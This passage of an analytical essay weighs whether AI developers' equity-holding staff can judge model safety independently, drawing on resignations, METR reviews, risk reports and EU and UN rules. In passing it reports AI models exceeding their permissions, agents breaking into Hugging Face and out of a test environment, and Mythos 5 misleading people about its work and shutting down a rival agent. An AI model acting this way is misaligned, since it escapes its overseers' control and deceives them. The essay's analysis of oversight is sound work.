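The experiments support the commenter. The advisers noticed about an eighth of the gap that their roles had created. *Conflict of Interest* (2004) suggests this may be because self-interest tends to work automatically, while people have to call their professional duties to mind. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals become compromised without realising it. Neither idea shows that this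 employee was biased. But his account of how his decisions felt can't show whether he was, because a biased person and an unbiased one could both have given it. He accepted that readers had no reason to take his word for it.

He had also cited his own behaviour as evidence. He had found it easy to pledge half of his equity to charity, and he thought that someone really steered by money would have tried harder to reduce his tax. This suggests that he is not especially greedy, but a person can be generous and careless about tax and still find it easier to believe good news about his employer. A matched pledge can even increase a donor's interest in the share price.

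He also pointed out that his colleagues owned far more equity than he did and wanted to give to much the same causes, so he would have nearly all the same charitable reasons to want Anthropic to succeed even if he owned no shares. If he is right, refusing equity would do little to make him neutral. But his interest in Anthropic's success would also be larger than his own shareholding suggests, so his argument should not reassure an outsider.

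He claimed that his social and professional surroundings distorted his judgement far more than his equity did, citing his friends and colleagues, his secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of being in the know. He guessed that choosing to live in Berkeley or in San Francisco could affect someone's views on AI ten times as much as owning equity.

The valuation experiments give this some support, since advisers favoured their clients without being paid to. Spending a few minutes getting to know the client made no significant difference, so the advisers seem to have been influenced mainly by having taken on the client's side, rather than by friendship. But the experimenters never gave anyone a financial stake without also putting them on a side, so they could not measure whether the stake or the side had more influence, and the figure of ten times is only his guess.

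The influence of equity is also hard to separate from the influence of colleagues at a company where most people own shares. Good news that makes most of the office richer may be more welcome there, even to an employee who owns no shares. Another commenter argued that a strong influence from colleagues is a reason to guard against both, because a larger bias does not make a smaller one harmless.

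Someone else in the discussion wondered whether a person whom equity could sway was right for the job. The reply was that even honourable people can talk themselves into things when the evidence is as unclear as it is on AI risk. The reply fits the experiments better, since the people who misjudged the lawsuit and the invented company were ordinary students and members of the public who were paid to get the answer right.

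### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's staff own a great deal of its equity, yet the company has held back a finished model, which suggests that equity does not reliably blind staff to bad news. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

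Staff at OpenAI ran those tests, saw the results as a problem and reported them, and the company then gave up income it had expected. Many of the people involved probably owned equity, though nobody has published their individual holdings. The case is good evidence against the claim that staff with shares cannot recognise or report a result that costs their employer money.

It is much weaker evidence about close calls. If 60 of the researcher's 200 transcripts had plainly shown deception, the model would have exceeded the 8 per cent limit however she read the unclear ones. GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed by a similarly wide margin, in which case even a badly biased team would have noticed. If it failed narrowly, the decision is more impressive. Outsiders would need the scores, and the limits OpenAI set before testing, to know which it was.

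OpenAI's decision to shelve the model could also have been good for shareholders. METR reported in August that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July during a cybersecurity evaluation. Another incident, with a model already known to exceed its permissions, could have brought lawsuits and new rules, and would have been especially damaging to a company that hoped to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's executives may have shelved the model because they were worried about safety, the share price, or both.

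Shelving the model may not have cost OpenAI much. The company had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, so customers had a recent model to pay for, and private investors were still investing in the company in November. Holding back its only competitive model for a year would have been a much harder test of whether OpenAI would put safety before money.

The testers who found the problem may have had different motives from the executives who made the decision. A tester can want to do her job well, worry about the harm the model might do, or want credit for catching a failure that others missed. An executive also has to think about regulators and investors, and usually owns far more equity. Concern for the share price could therefore explain the company's decision without having influenced the test result.

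Decisions like this one are also easier to notice than the opposite mistake. Journalists may find out when a company shelves a planned release. But if its researchers read an unclear result too generously and the model goes on sale, there is nothing unusual to notice unless the model later causes harm or someone else tests it and disagrees. A better check would have outside testers rate the same transcripts, over many releases, without knowing the company's conclusions. If the company's own researchers kept reaching the more reassuring answer when the evidence was unclear, that would suggest bias, though it wouldn't show whether equity had caused it.

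## Weighing what researchers say and what their silence shows

Outsiders can rarely rerun a researcher's tests or find out what influenced her judgement, but they can ask how likely she would have been to make a given claim if it were false.

A statement is evidence to the extent that people would make it more often if it were true than if it were false. Listeners start with some odds that the claim is true, and multiply them by:

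P(statement, if the claim is true) ÷ P(statement, if the claim is false)

Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the statement should not change anyone's mind, however confident or well qualified the speaker is.

Suppose a researcher announces that her employer's new model is safe. She would say this 90 per cent of the time if the model were safe and 60 per cent of the time if it were not, because her employer wants to hear it and she may have convinced herself. Her announcement is 1.5 times as likely if the model is safe, so a listener who started at even odds should now think it 60 per cent likely that the model is safe. Suppose instead that a colleague warns that the model is dangerous, which he would do 20 per cent of the time if it were and 5 per cent of the time if it were not. His warning is four times as likely if the model is dangerous, so a listener who started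 at even odds should now think it 80 per cent likely that the model is dangerous.

With these invented numbers, the warning is stronger evidence because people seldom warn without cause. But a researcher who warns about every new model, whatever the tests show, tells listeners as little as one who reassures them about every model.

### What it means when nobody objects

In a hypothetical example, ten researchers have studied a safety case, a developer's argument that a model is safe enough to release. Each researcher has a 40 per cent chance of doubting the safety case if it is bad and a 10 per cent chance if it is good. An outsider who thinks it is equally likely to be good or bad waits to see whether any of them objects.

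Suppose half of the researchers who have doubts say so publicly. Each researcher then has a 20 per cent chance of objecting if the case is bad and a 5 per cent chance if it is good. The chance that all ten stay silent is about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰) if the case is bad and about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰) if it is good. Hearing no objection should therefore raise the outsider's confidence in the safety case from 50 to about 85 per cent.

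At another company, contracts and the fear of losing equity mean that only 2 per cent of doubters speak. The researchers have just as many doubts, but the chance that all ten stay silent is about 92 per cent if the case is bad and 98 per cent if it is good. Hearing nothing raises the outsider's confidence only to about 52 per cent.

The same method shows what to make of one or two objections:

| Researchers who object | Confidence in the safety case if half of doubters speak | If 2 per cent of doubters speak |
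|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52% |
| One | 54% | 21% |
| Two | 20% | 6% |

A single critic at the first company shouldn't alarm the outsider, since one or two people in a group of ten will usually doubt even a good safety case. At the second company, a single critic should worry the outsider about as much as two would at the first. This assumes that only people with real doubts object. If some former employees would attack the company whatever they thought of the model, a single critic is weaker evidence of a problem.

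The calculation also assumes that the researchers decide independently whether to speak, but they may watch one another. Suppose there is an even chance that the mood at the company lets every doubter speak and an even chance that it silences them all. On average, half of the doubters still speak, but silence now raises the outsider's confidence only to 57 per cent, because one cause could have silenced all ten. Colleagues may also share the same mistaken belief about the model, in which case none of them would have doubts to voice.

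A secret agreement does further damage because the outsider does not know which column of the table applies. If he thinks it equally likely that half of doubters speak and that only 2 per cent do, hearing nothing raises his confidence to about 61 per cent. It also makes him more suspicious of the company, since he should now think it about 73 per cent likely that something is keeping doubters from speaking.

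Secret agreements at some developers also hurt companies that let their staff speak freely. Outsiders who know about the agreements can reasonably suspect the other developers, so they will be less reassured than they should be when an honest company's staff raise no concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic both had such agreements until mid-2024, so it is hard to learn much from their former employees' silence before then. Their silence since is more informative, at least about opinions, but confidentiality agreements can still explain why someone has not mentioned an unpublished test result.

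### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the AI industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he argued that their safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies making such decisions alone.

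A statement against interest harms the speaker if people believe it or act on it. American courts accept some second-hand testimony about such statements, reasoning that a sensible person would not say something so damaging to herself unless she believed it. Coxon's announcement partly fits this description.

His resignation cost him his equity. He had been at Anthropic for four months, he told Axios, and its staff must stay for six before any of their equity vests. If he had waited two more months, he could have kept some of it and then published the same warning.

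Nobody has reported how large his grant was. Suppose it was worth $1 million at the price in Anthropic's April tender offer and would have vested evenly over four years. At the November listing price, the whole grant would have been worth $3.2 million, and the first six months' share about $400,000. So staying two more months might have earned him several hundred thousand dollars, though he could not have known the listing price in September.

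The post itself could have cost him money in a different way. Once he had resigned, Anthropic's share price no longer affected him, and he told Axios that he had nothing to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But he still owned equity in OpenAI, which would probably lose value if politicians responded to his warning by restricting AI development. He was harder on OpenAI than on Anthropic, so he doesn't seem to have been aiming for a scare that hurt only Anthropic, which might have helped OpenAI, its closest rival. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas he thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but felt locked in a race.

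Coxon also gained publicity. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* points out that he gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, and that he had a Wikipedia article by the next day. He has talked of becoming an independent commentator or working for an auditing agency, and fame will help with either. But he could not have counted on it. Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) compares the more than 100 million views of Coxon's post with about 6 million for Jan Leike's in 2024 and 1 million for another Anthropic researcher's in February 2026. Most people who resign in protest can expect much less attention.

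All this is good evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote. The evidence of Daniel Kokotajlo's sincerity is stronger, because he expected to lose most of his family's existing wealth, while Coxon gave up pay he had not yet earned.

Coxon's sacrifice does not show that he was right, because people give up money for mistaken beliefs as readily as for correct ones. To judge his accuracy, outsiders have to ask what he was in a position to know. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, thinks Coxon exaggerates the danger. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus accepts that someone with three years' experience at the two companies can testify to what people there think. He sees much less reason to trust Coxon, or his colleagues, on how a machine could wipe out humanity, which depends on how wars and societies work as well as on computer science.

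Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Most alignment work and safety testing happens in other teams, so he had probably seen less of it than the people who do it. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He was therefore resigning over where he thought competition would lead.

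That admission is credible because it weakened his case. Someone trying to damage Anthropic would have left it out. He also told the Wall Street Journal that he had found the company's safety efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which someone with that aim would be unlikely to say.

Coxon's best-supported claim is that the developers' staff "earnestly believe" AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Three safety researchers who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, said the claim was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another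 safety team there, agreed that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", Lichtenberg reports.

Their support makes it much more likely that such fears are common at Anthropic, but it adds less to the case that the fears are justified. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate of something that has never happened. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* expresses doubt that anyone has a framework for calculating such a number, although it also warns critics against dismissing the researchers as scaremongers.

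Marks also said that "in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Senior employees usually own more equity, so if shares made people complacent, one might expect them to be less concerned. But many of Anthropic's senior people joined early because they were already worried about AI, and Marks was giving his impression rather than survey results.

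The size of Coxon's audience should not affect anyone's judgement of whether he is right. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. Leike made a similar complaint to a much smaller audience in 2024, and he had led a team working on the problem.

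### Whether warnings of catastrophe are marketing

Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Many people suspect that it was, or at least that it worked like one. If talk of extinction helps AI companies sell their products and shares, employees who warn of it are not speaking against their own interests, and outsiders lose one reason to believe them.

The objection does not require anyone to be lying. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026), a professor of communication argues that a warning can be advertising, "intentional or not", even when the danger is real. Investors have spent enormous sums on AI and need to believe that it is extraordinarily powerful. He writes that if AI could end civilisation, it can surely deal with some emails. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) makes the same argument from the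 left. It says that people who warn that their work might destroy humanity are also claiming that it is supremely important, and that the warnings have not hurt business.

*AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, in The Straits Times, offers a possible psychological explanation. Studies going back to the 1940s have found that admitting an argument's weaknesses can make it more persuasive, especially to a sceptical audience. The article also describes how OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 as too dangerous to release, then released it later without disaster.

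One common reply is that these fears are older than the companies. According to the record on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, for example, appeared in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. The companies did not invent the fear, but they could still use it, and Krueger conceded that their chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

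Smith (2026) replies in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* that the warnings would make terrible advertising. He imagines a salesman offering a microwave oven that is sure to paralyse the customer's family and has up to a 25 per cent chance of destroying the human race, which few people would buy. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sell AI and have both dismissed such fears, so plainly a company can promote AI without such warnings.

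That reply applies better to customers than to investors. A customer might refuse to have a dangerous machine at home, while an investor might want a share of the profits from the most powerful technology in history. Demand for Anthropic's shares was strong two months after Coxon's post, so the warnings did not put investors off, though they may not have attracted any either. Marcus thinks that years of such talk have made the developers richer, and that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" each time. But developers' sales were growing over the same period, which is a simpler explanation for much of the investment.

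Some sceptics now believe that the fears are sincere. The computer scientist Cal Newport, who considers superintelligence a fairy tale, writes that his conversations with people close to the companies have convinced him that a real commitment to futurist ideas drives much of their behaviour. Serazio, however, thinks a sincere warning can sell shares as well as a cynical one.

Some evidence suggests that warnings have hurt the companies. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* reports that within days of Coxon's post, Sam Altman called it inadvisable for OpenAI to list its shares in 2026, citing growing concern about safety. The post probably did not cause that decision, or not by itself, since Nolan had reported the day after the post that OpenAI's listing was already slipping towards 2027, and Globes leaves open whether the delay was planned anyway. If the post did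 cause it, Coxon delayed his own chance to sell his OpenAI equity on the open market.

The political response is more clearly bad for AI developers. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development. Sanders may never get the votes, but no AI developer's marketing department would want to help him get them.

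The best way to judge whether a warning is marketing is to look at what it claims. In April 2026, Anthropic said its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding software flaws. The warning raised a serious safety concern and also advertised the model's skill. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its permissions is much less flattering, because customers want a model that follows instructions.

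Coxon's remarks can be sorted in the same way. "Do not underestimate the power of this technology" could appear in an advertisement, but "Neither company is acting responsibly" could not, especially at Anthropic, which had attracted customers partly by promising to develop AI responsibly. Hubinger, the head of alignment science, also did not help sell shares by admitting that the company has no plan for one of its most important problems. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that many people still took his post for fear marketing ahead of the listing, while others called it a public-relations blunder. Since observers disagreed about whether the post helped or hurt Anthropic, Hubinger could hardly have relied on making money from it.

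An employee's general warning about extinction deserves only a little extra weight as a statement against her interest, because nobody can be sure that it is one. Her report of a defect in a product that her employer is trying to sell deserves more.

### A letter that the employers endorsed

In July 2026, after OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment, staff at several frontier developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. Nolan gives more than 1,300, perhaps from a later count. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

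The letter shows that by 2026 a researcher at these companies could publicly support slowing AI down alongside some of her most senior colleagues. That is a real change from 2024, when all four current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter did so anonymously.

A researcher's signature shows much less about whether she could criticise her own employer. The signatories wanted the government to help slow the whole industry, so they were not asking any one company to fall behind its rivals. They did not accuse a named company of hiding a test result or releasing a model too early. A researcher under a strict non-disparagement clause could have signed without fear of breaking it.

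A signature on a letter can be better evidence that a company tolerates dissent when the company opposes the letter, even though far fewer staff would sign it. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to tolerate dissent or to punish it. If 10 per cent of staff would sign a letter the company endorses when dissent is tolerated, and 9 per cent would sign when it is punished, one signature would raise the outsider's confidence that the company tolerates dissent only from 50 to 53 per cent. Now suppose the letter demands that the company withdraw its latest model, which the company opposes. If 5 per cent would sign when dissent is tolerated and 0.5 per cent when it is punished, one signature would raise the outsider's confidence from 50 to 91 per cent.

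An employer's endorsement also makes the number of signatures harder to interpret. Some people may have signed because their bosses had, or because they thought it would look odd not to. Others may have fully agreed with the letter but not signed because they disliked open letters. Olson counted more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI combined. The number of signatories, some of whom worked at Meta, was roughly a tenth of that. Those who didn't sign were not necessarily happy with the pace of development.

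The posts by Hubinger and Marks are better evidence about Anthropic. Both men confirmed a former colleague's unwelcome claims under their own names, weeks before the company hoped to sell its shares, and Marks stressed that he was speaking for himself. But their posts were close to the company's own position. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for slower AI development in the same week, Globes reports. An Anthropic researcher who says that AI is moving too fast is therefore taking a smaller risk than one who says that Amodei is misleading the public about a particular model. The letter and the posts give little idea of what would happen to the second researcher.

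### Vague and disputed departures

Most departures from AI developers give outsiders less information than Coxon's did. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team since it began in 2025, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". He blamed a series of interconnected crises, including AI. About Anthropic, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The American Bazaar took this to mean that the company's conduct did not match its public statements on safety.

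He may have meant that. He would have had good reason to write that sentence if Anthropic had broken a promise about testing, but he could also have written it about ordinary compromises at work, including his own. Since it fits both so well, it should barely change anyone's opinion of Anthropic's models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* made fun of the letter, which had footnotes and in which he said he would study poetry and become "invisible".

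Sharma may have given no details because of a confidentiality agreement, or because he had none to give. A journalist could have learned more by asking him whether he had seen the company ignore a safety result, and whether he was free to answer. Either a plain no to the first question or a refusal to answer the second would have been informative.

The reasons for other departures are disputed. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company denies that it dismissed her for objecting, and outsiders do not know whether it did, so her dismissal is not proof that OpenAI punishes critics.

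Her former colleagues may not know either, and they have to decide whether to voice their own doubts. If the dispute frightened enough of them that only a quarter of doubters spoke up instead of half, hearing no objections from ten researchers would raise an outsider's confidence in a safety case to 69 per cent instead of 85. This would hold even if OpenAI's account of the dismissal were entirely true.

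## Deciding whether staff judgements count as independent expert opinion

A regulator who asks for independent expert opinion wants someone who knows enough to answer the question and has nothing to gain from one answer over another. An alignment researcher may know more than anyone else about how her employer's latest model behaves, but she is not independent if she owns $8 million of the company's shares. An independent person, such as a retired statistics professor who owns no AI shares, may lack the expertise because he has never tested a frontier model.

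Anthropic treats expertise and independence as separate requirements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company asks for both in the outsiders who assess its models, and says they "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating". Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the danger from the company's models in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and Anthropic published two reviews of their work. It called METR's review "independent" and its own staff's review "internal", although one of the internal reviewers was Evan Hubinger, whose expertise is not in doubt.

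### The "low" rating for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In its *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company concluded that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low", where misalignment means that a model pursues goals nobody intended it to have. Anthropic's own staff made this judgement and set out their reasoning in the company's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, more than five weeks before the model's release.

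The staff divided their case into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", a serious fault that affects a model's behaviour almost everywhere and that Anthropic has missed. The staff based this partly on experience with earlier models and partly on their own alignment tests. Other claims concern faults that appear only in certain situations, and whether monitoring would limit the damage. The staff also listed ways they could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

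Words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" appear throughout the argument. They are judgements by people who know the models well, and another expert could choose different words for the same data. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, Anthropic's staff raised their overall risk rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August, after tests in which Mythos 5 misled people about the quality of its work and shut down a competing AI agent. This suggests that they were not simply repeating what suited their employer, although a "low" rating still let Anthropic keep releasing models.

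The system card's executive summary mentions outside testing only for AI R&D, meaning how far AI is speeding up AI development. METR (2026) had 10 business days to test Opus 5.5 on five tasks and took no payment. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit, and METR then approved the final text. METR said it had not tried to assess whether the model had "particular alignment properties".

A month later, three METR researchers examined the reasoning behind the misalignment rating (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026: *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic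 Versus Anthropic*, they questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

METR's tests of Opus 5.5 therefore did not assess its alignment, and its review of Anthropic's alignment argument involved no testing of the model. The review makes Anthropic's conclusion more credible, because skilled outsiders read the full argument and found the conclusion reasonable. But it does not confirm that Anthropic's alignment tests were sound, or that Opus 5.5 would have done as well on tests designed by someone else.

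METR's longer study of AI R&D at Anthropic shows that closer examination can change an assessment. In the system card, Anthropic had written that its measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development because of AI, and that outside testing was consistent with this. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. In November it estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that AI was the main reason. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development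 amid slowdown calls*, METR said the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

Anthropic's September statement could still be correct, since METR did not attribute the whole doubling to AI. But METR's conclusion after 11 weeks with the company's data was less reassuring than its conclusion after 10 days with the model. METR's October review of the misalignment rating rested on far less evidence.

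### What institutions mean by "independent"

The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to help enforce its rules. Article 68, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, lists expertise and "independence from any provider" as separate conditions for members. A provider is a company or other body that develops AI systems or models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires that, during the two-year term, a member be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship with such a provider" that could affect her independence.

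The rule excludes anyone who currently works for a developer. A researcher who resigned last month could qualify, because the rule applies only during the term. It is less clear whether she could keep her shares. The regulation does not mention shares, and someone who buys Alphabet stock through a broker has no contract with Alphabet. But a former employee may still be bound by a stock agreement that limits when she can sell, or by a non-disparagement agreement. Both are contracts with the company, and the Commission could reasonably decide that either one affects her independence.

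Panel members must also declare any interest that people might reasonably think compromises them, including relevant circumstances of close family members. The panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. A member in Holden Karnofsky's position would have to declare his wife's role at Anthropic. The Commission considers conflicts again when it assigns work, so it could keep a member who owned Alphabet shares off a case about Google.

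The Commission's original draft set a stricter test, requiring members to have no conflict of interest at all. The final version narrowed this to independence from model providers (LexisNexis, *EU AI Act secondary legislation*, 2025). In June 2026, the Commission appointed 60 members with experience in industry and other fields (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The stricter test might have excluded many people who had recently worked on frontier models.

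The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence is also meant to be independent, but in a different sense. Member states asked for "independence, scientific credibility and rigour" in the General Assembly resolution that set out its terms, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the 40 members would serve "in their personal capacity". CGTN (2026) reported him as saying that they would be "independent of any government, company or institution".

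Leila Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, says the members come from the private sector as well as other places. Independence here seems to mean that members speak for themselves and take no instructions from their employers. A developer's researcher could do that while still earning her salary and shares. A July 2025 draft of the terms (United Nations, 2025) would have required candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. Readers would then know about a member's shares, but holding them would not disqualify her.

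More than 100 specialists, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, write the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence. The report describes them as independent experts with full discretion over its content. This discretion protects them from pressure by the governments that support the project, but it does not address their financial holdings. AI companies commented on drafts of the first edition, so their staff could contribute without being authors.

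California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments. It does not define what makes an evaluator independent, so readers of a disclosure still have to find out who paid the evaluators and what the evaluators own.

Financial auditing has much stricter rules. Under US securities regulations, an accountant who works on a company's audit may not own any of its shares. A former employee of the company may join the audit firm, but she may not help audit the years when she worked there. A similar rule for AI would let a former Anthropic researcher who had sold her shares assess models built after she left, but not the ones she helped build.

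| Standard | Current employee | Recent leaver | Shareholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Excluded | Can qualify, unless a remaining contract could affect her independence | No explicit ban, but must declare any interest that might compromise her |
| UN scientific panel | Can apparently qualify in a personal capacity | Can apparently qualify | No apparent ban |
| Anthropic's rule for outside evaluators | Excluded | Can qualify if she no longer owns equity or depends on the company | Excluded |
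| US rules for financial auditors | Excluded | Excluded from auditing the years she worked there | Excluded |

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September but still owned OpenAI equity, so whether he counted as independent depended on the standard applied. He might have qualified for the EU panel, depending on the terms of his equity. Anthropic's rule would not have prevented him from evaluating Anthropic, but the same rule at OpenAI would have prevented him from evaluating OpenAI.

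The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and strong public support. The statement does not specify whose views count towards the consensus, how large a majority would be broad, or who would measure it.

Suppose that 80 per cent of the alignment researchers employed by developers one day believe that superintelligence would be safe, and 40 per cent of those outside agree. Estimates of the share of researchers who work for developers range from a seventh to two fifths. The low estimate would put agreement across the whole field at 46 per cent, and the high estimate would put it at 56 per cent. If staff did not count, the figure would be 40 per cent. People could therefore disagree about whether a majority existed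 even if they agreed about what every researcher believed.

### Treating staff as witnesses

Excluding staff altogether avoids having to estimate how much a person's shares affect her judgement. A body that decides whether a company may release a model also needs public trust, and people may not trust a panel whose members profit when it approves a release.

Ignoring what staff know would mean losing valuable evidence. METR relied on interviews with Anthropic's employees to understand how far AI was speeding up their work. It would also exclude Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, although the admission was unflattering to his employer and he was unusually well placed to make it. The EU regulation excludes staff from membership of its panel but still allows the panel to hear from them. The panel may hold hearings with interested parties, and its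 members can ask the Commission to request information from a developer.

The opposite approach is to count staff judgements fully, because staff have the best access and many of the necessary skills. Recent events give this some support, since insiders seem to have been closer to the truth about the pace of AI progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reports that people inside the developers had been loudly warning about fast progress, while METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

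A company's published conclusion can differ from what its staff know. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote after METR's November report that many of its conclusions matched his own, yet METR found that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. An outsider who took the public report as the full view of Anthropic's experts would have been misled, even if those experts had all judged the matter correctly.

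Skilled people can also reach a conclusion that their evidence does not support. Anthropic's staff argued in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating research was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". The risk may still have been very low, but a decision-maker who only counted expert opinions inside Anthropic would not have learned that the published argument was weak.

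Some people trust developers' judgements more because the companies have given things up for the sake of caution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in reply to a critic. Among other examples, he said that the company had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, and so probably lost much of a lead of several months. That is a reason to think Anthropic takes some dangers seriously, but not much reason to think its staff have enough evidence to call the risk of misalignment low.

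Courts offer a better model than either extreme. A US federal judge must withdraw from a case if she owns even one share in a company involved as a party, but a witness who owns a million shares may still testify, and the other side's lawyer can ask her about them. The judge has to be impartial because she decides the case, while the witness only has to tell the court what she knows.

If alignment researchers were treated as witnesses, they would describe which tests they ran, what the model did, which tests they dropped for lack of time and whether anyone objected. Someone without a stake would decide whether the testing was sufficient. Researchers could still explain why they thought it was, and a good explanation should persuade people. But it would have to rely on evidence that others could examine, since the researchers' own confidence would carry little weight.

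"Sufficient" also covers two decisions. One is whether the evidence supports a rating of "low", which takes technical skill. The other is whether a low risk is acceptable. Even if everyone agrees that a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, an alignment researcher has no more right than a nurse or a farmer to decide whether the benefits justify that risk, and she may receive far more of the benefits than they do.

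A researcher's facts are hard to separate from her judgements when she has to decide whether an ambiguous transcript shows deception. If she reports only that the failure rate was 7.5 per cent, readers have to rely on her judgement of those cases. Her evidence is more useful if she shares the transcripts, including the unclear ones, so that other people can judge them for themselves.

People who assess expert evidence may also end up depending on the experts if they know less than the experts do. METR had the skill and access to form its own view of AI R&D at Anthropic, but its readers did not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He said that revealing what caused the speed-up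 would help other companies go faster. That is a plausible reason, but outsiders still have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

The approach should also allow an exception for statements against interest. If a researcher says publicly that the evidence for her company's model is not good enough, outsiders should give that judgement more weight than a reassuring one from the same person. They should still ask whether she has another motive, such as a dispute with her manager or a job offer from a competitor.

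### Outsiders have interests too

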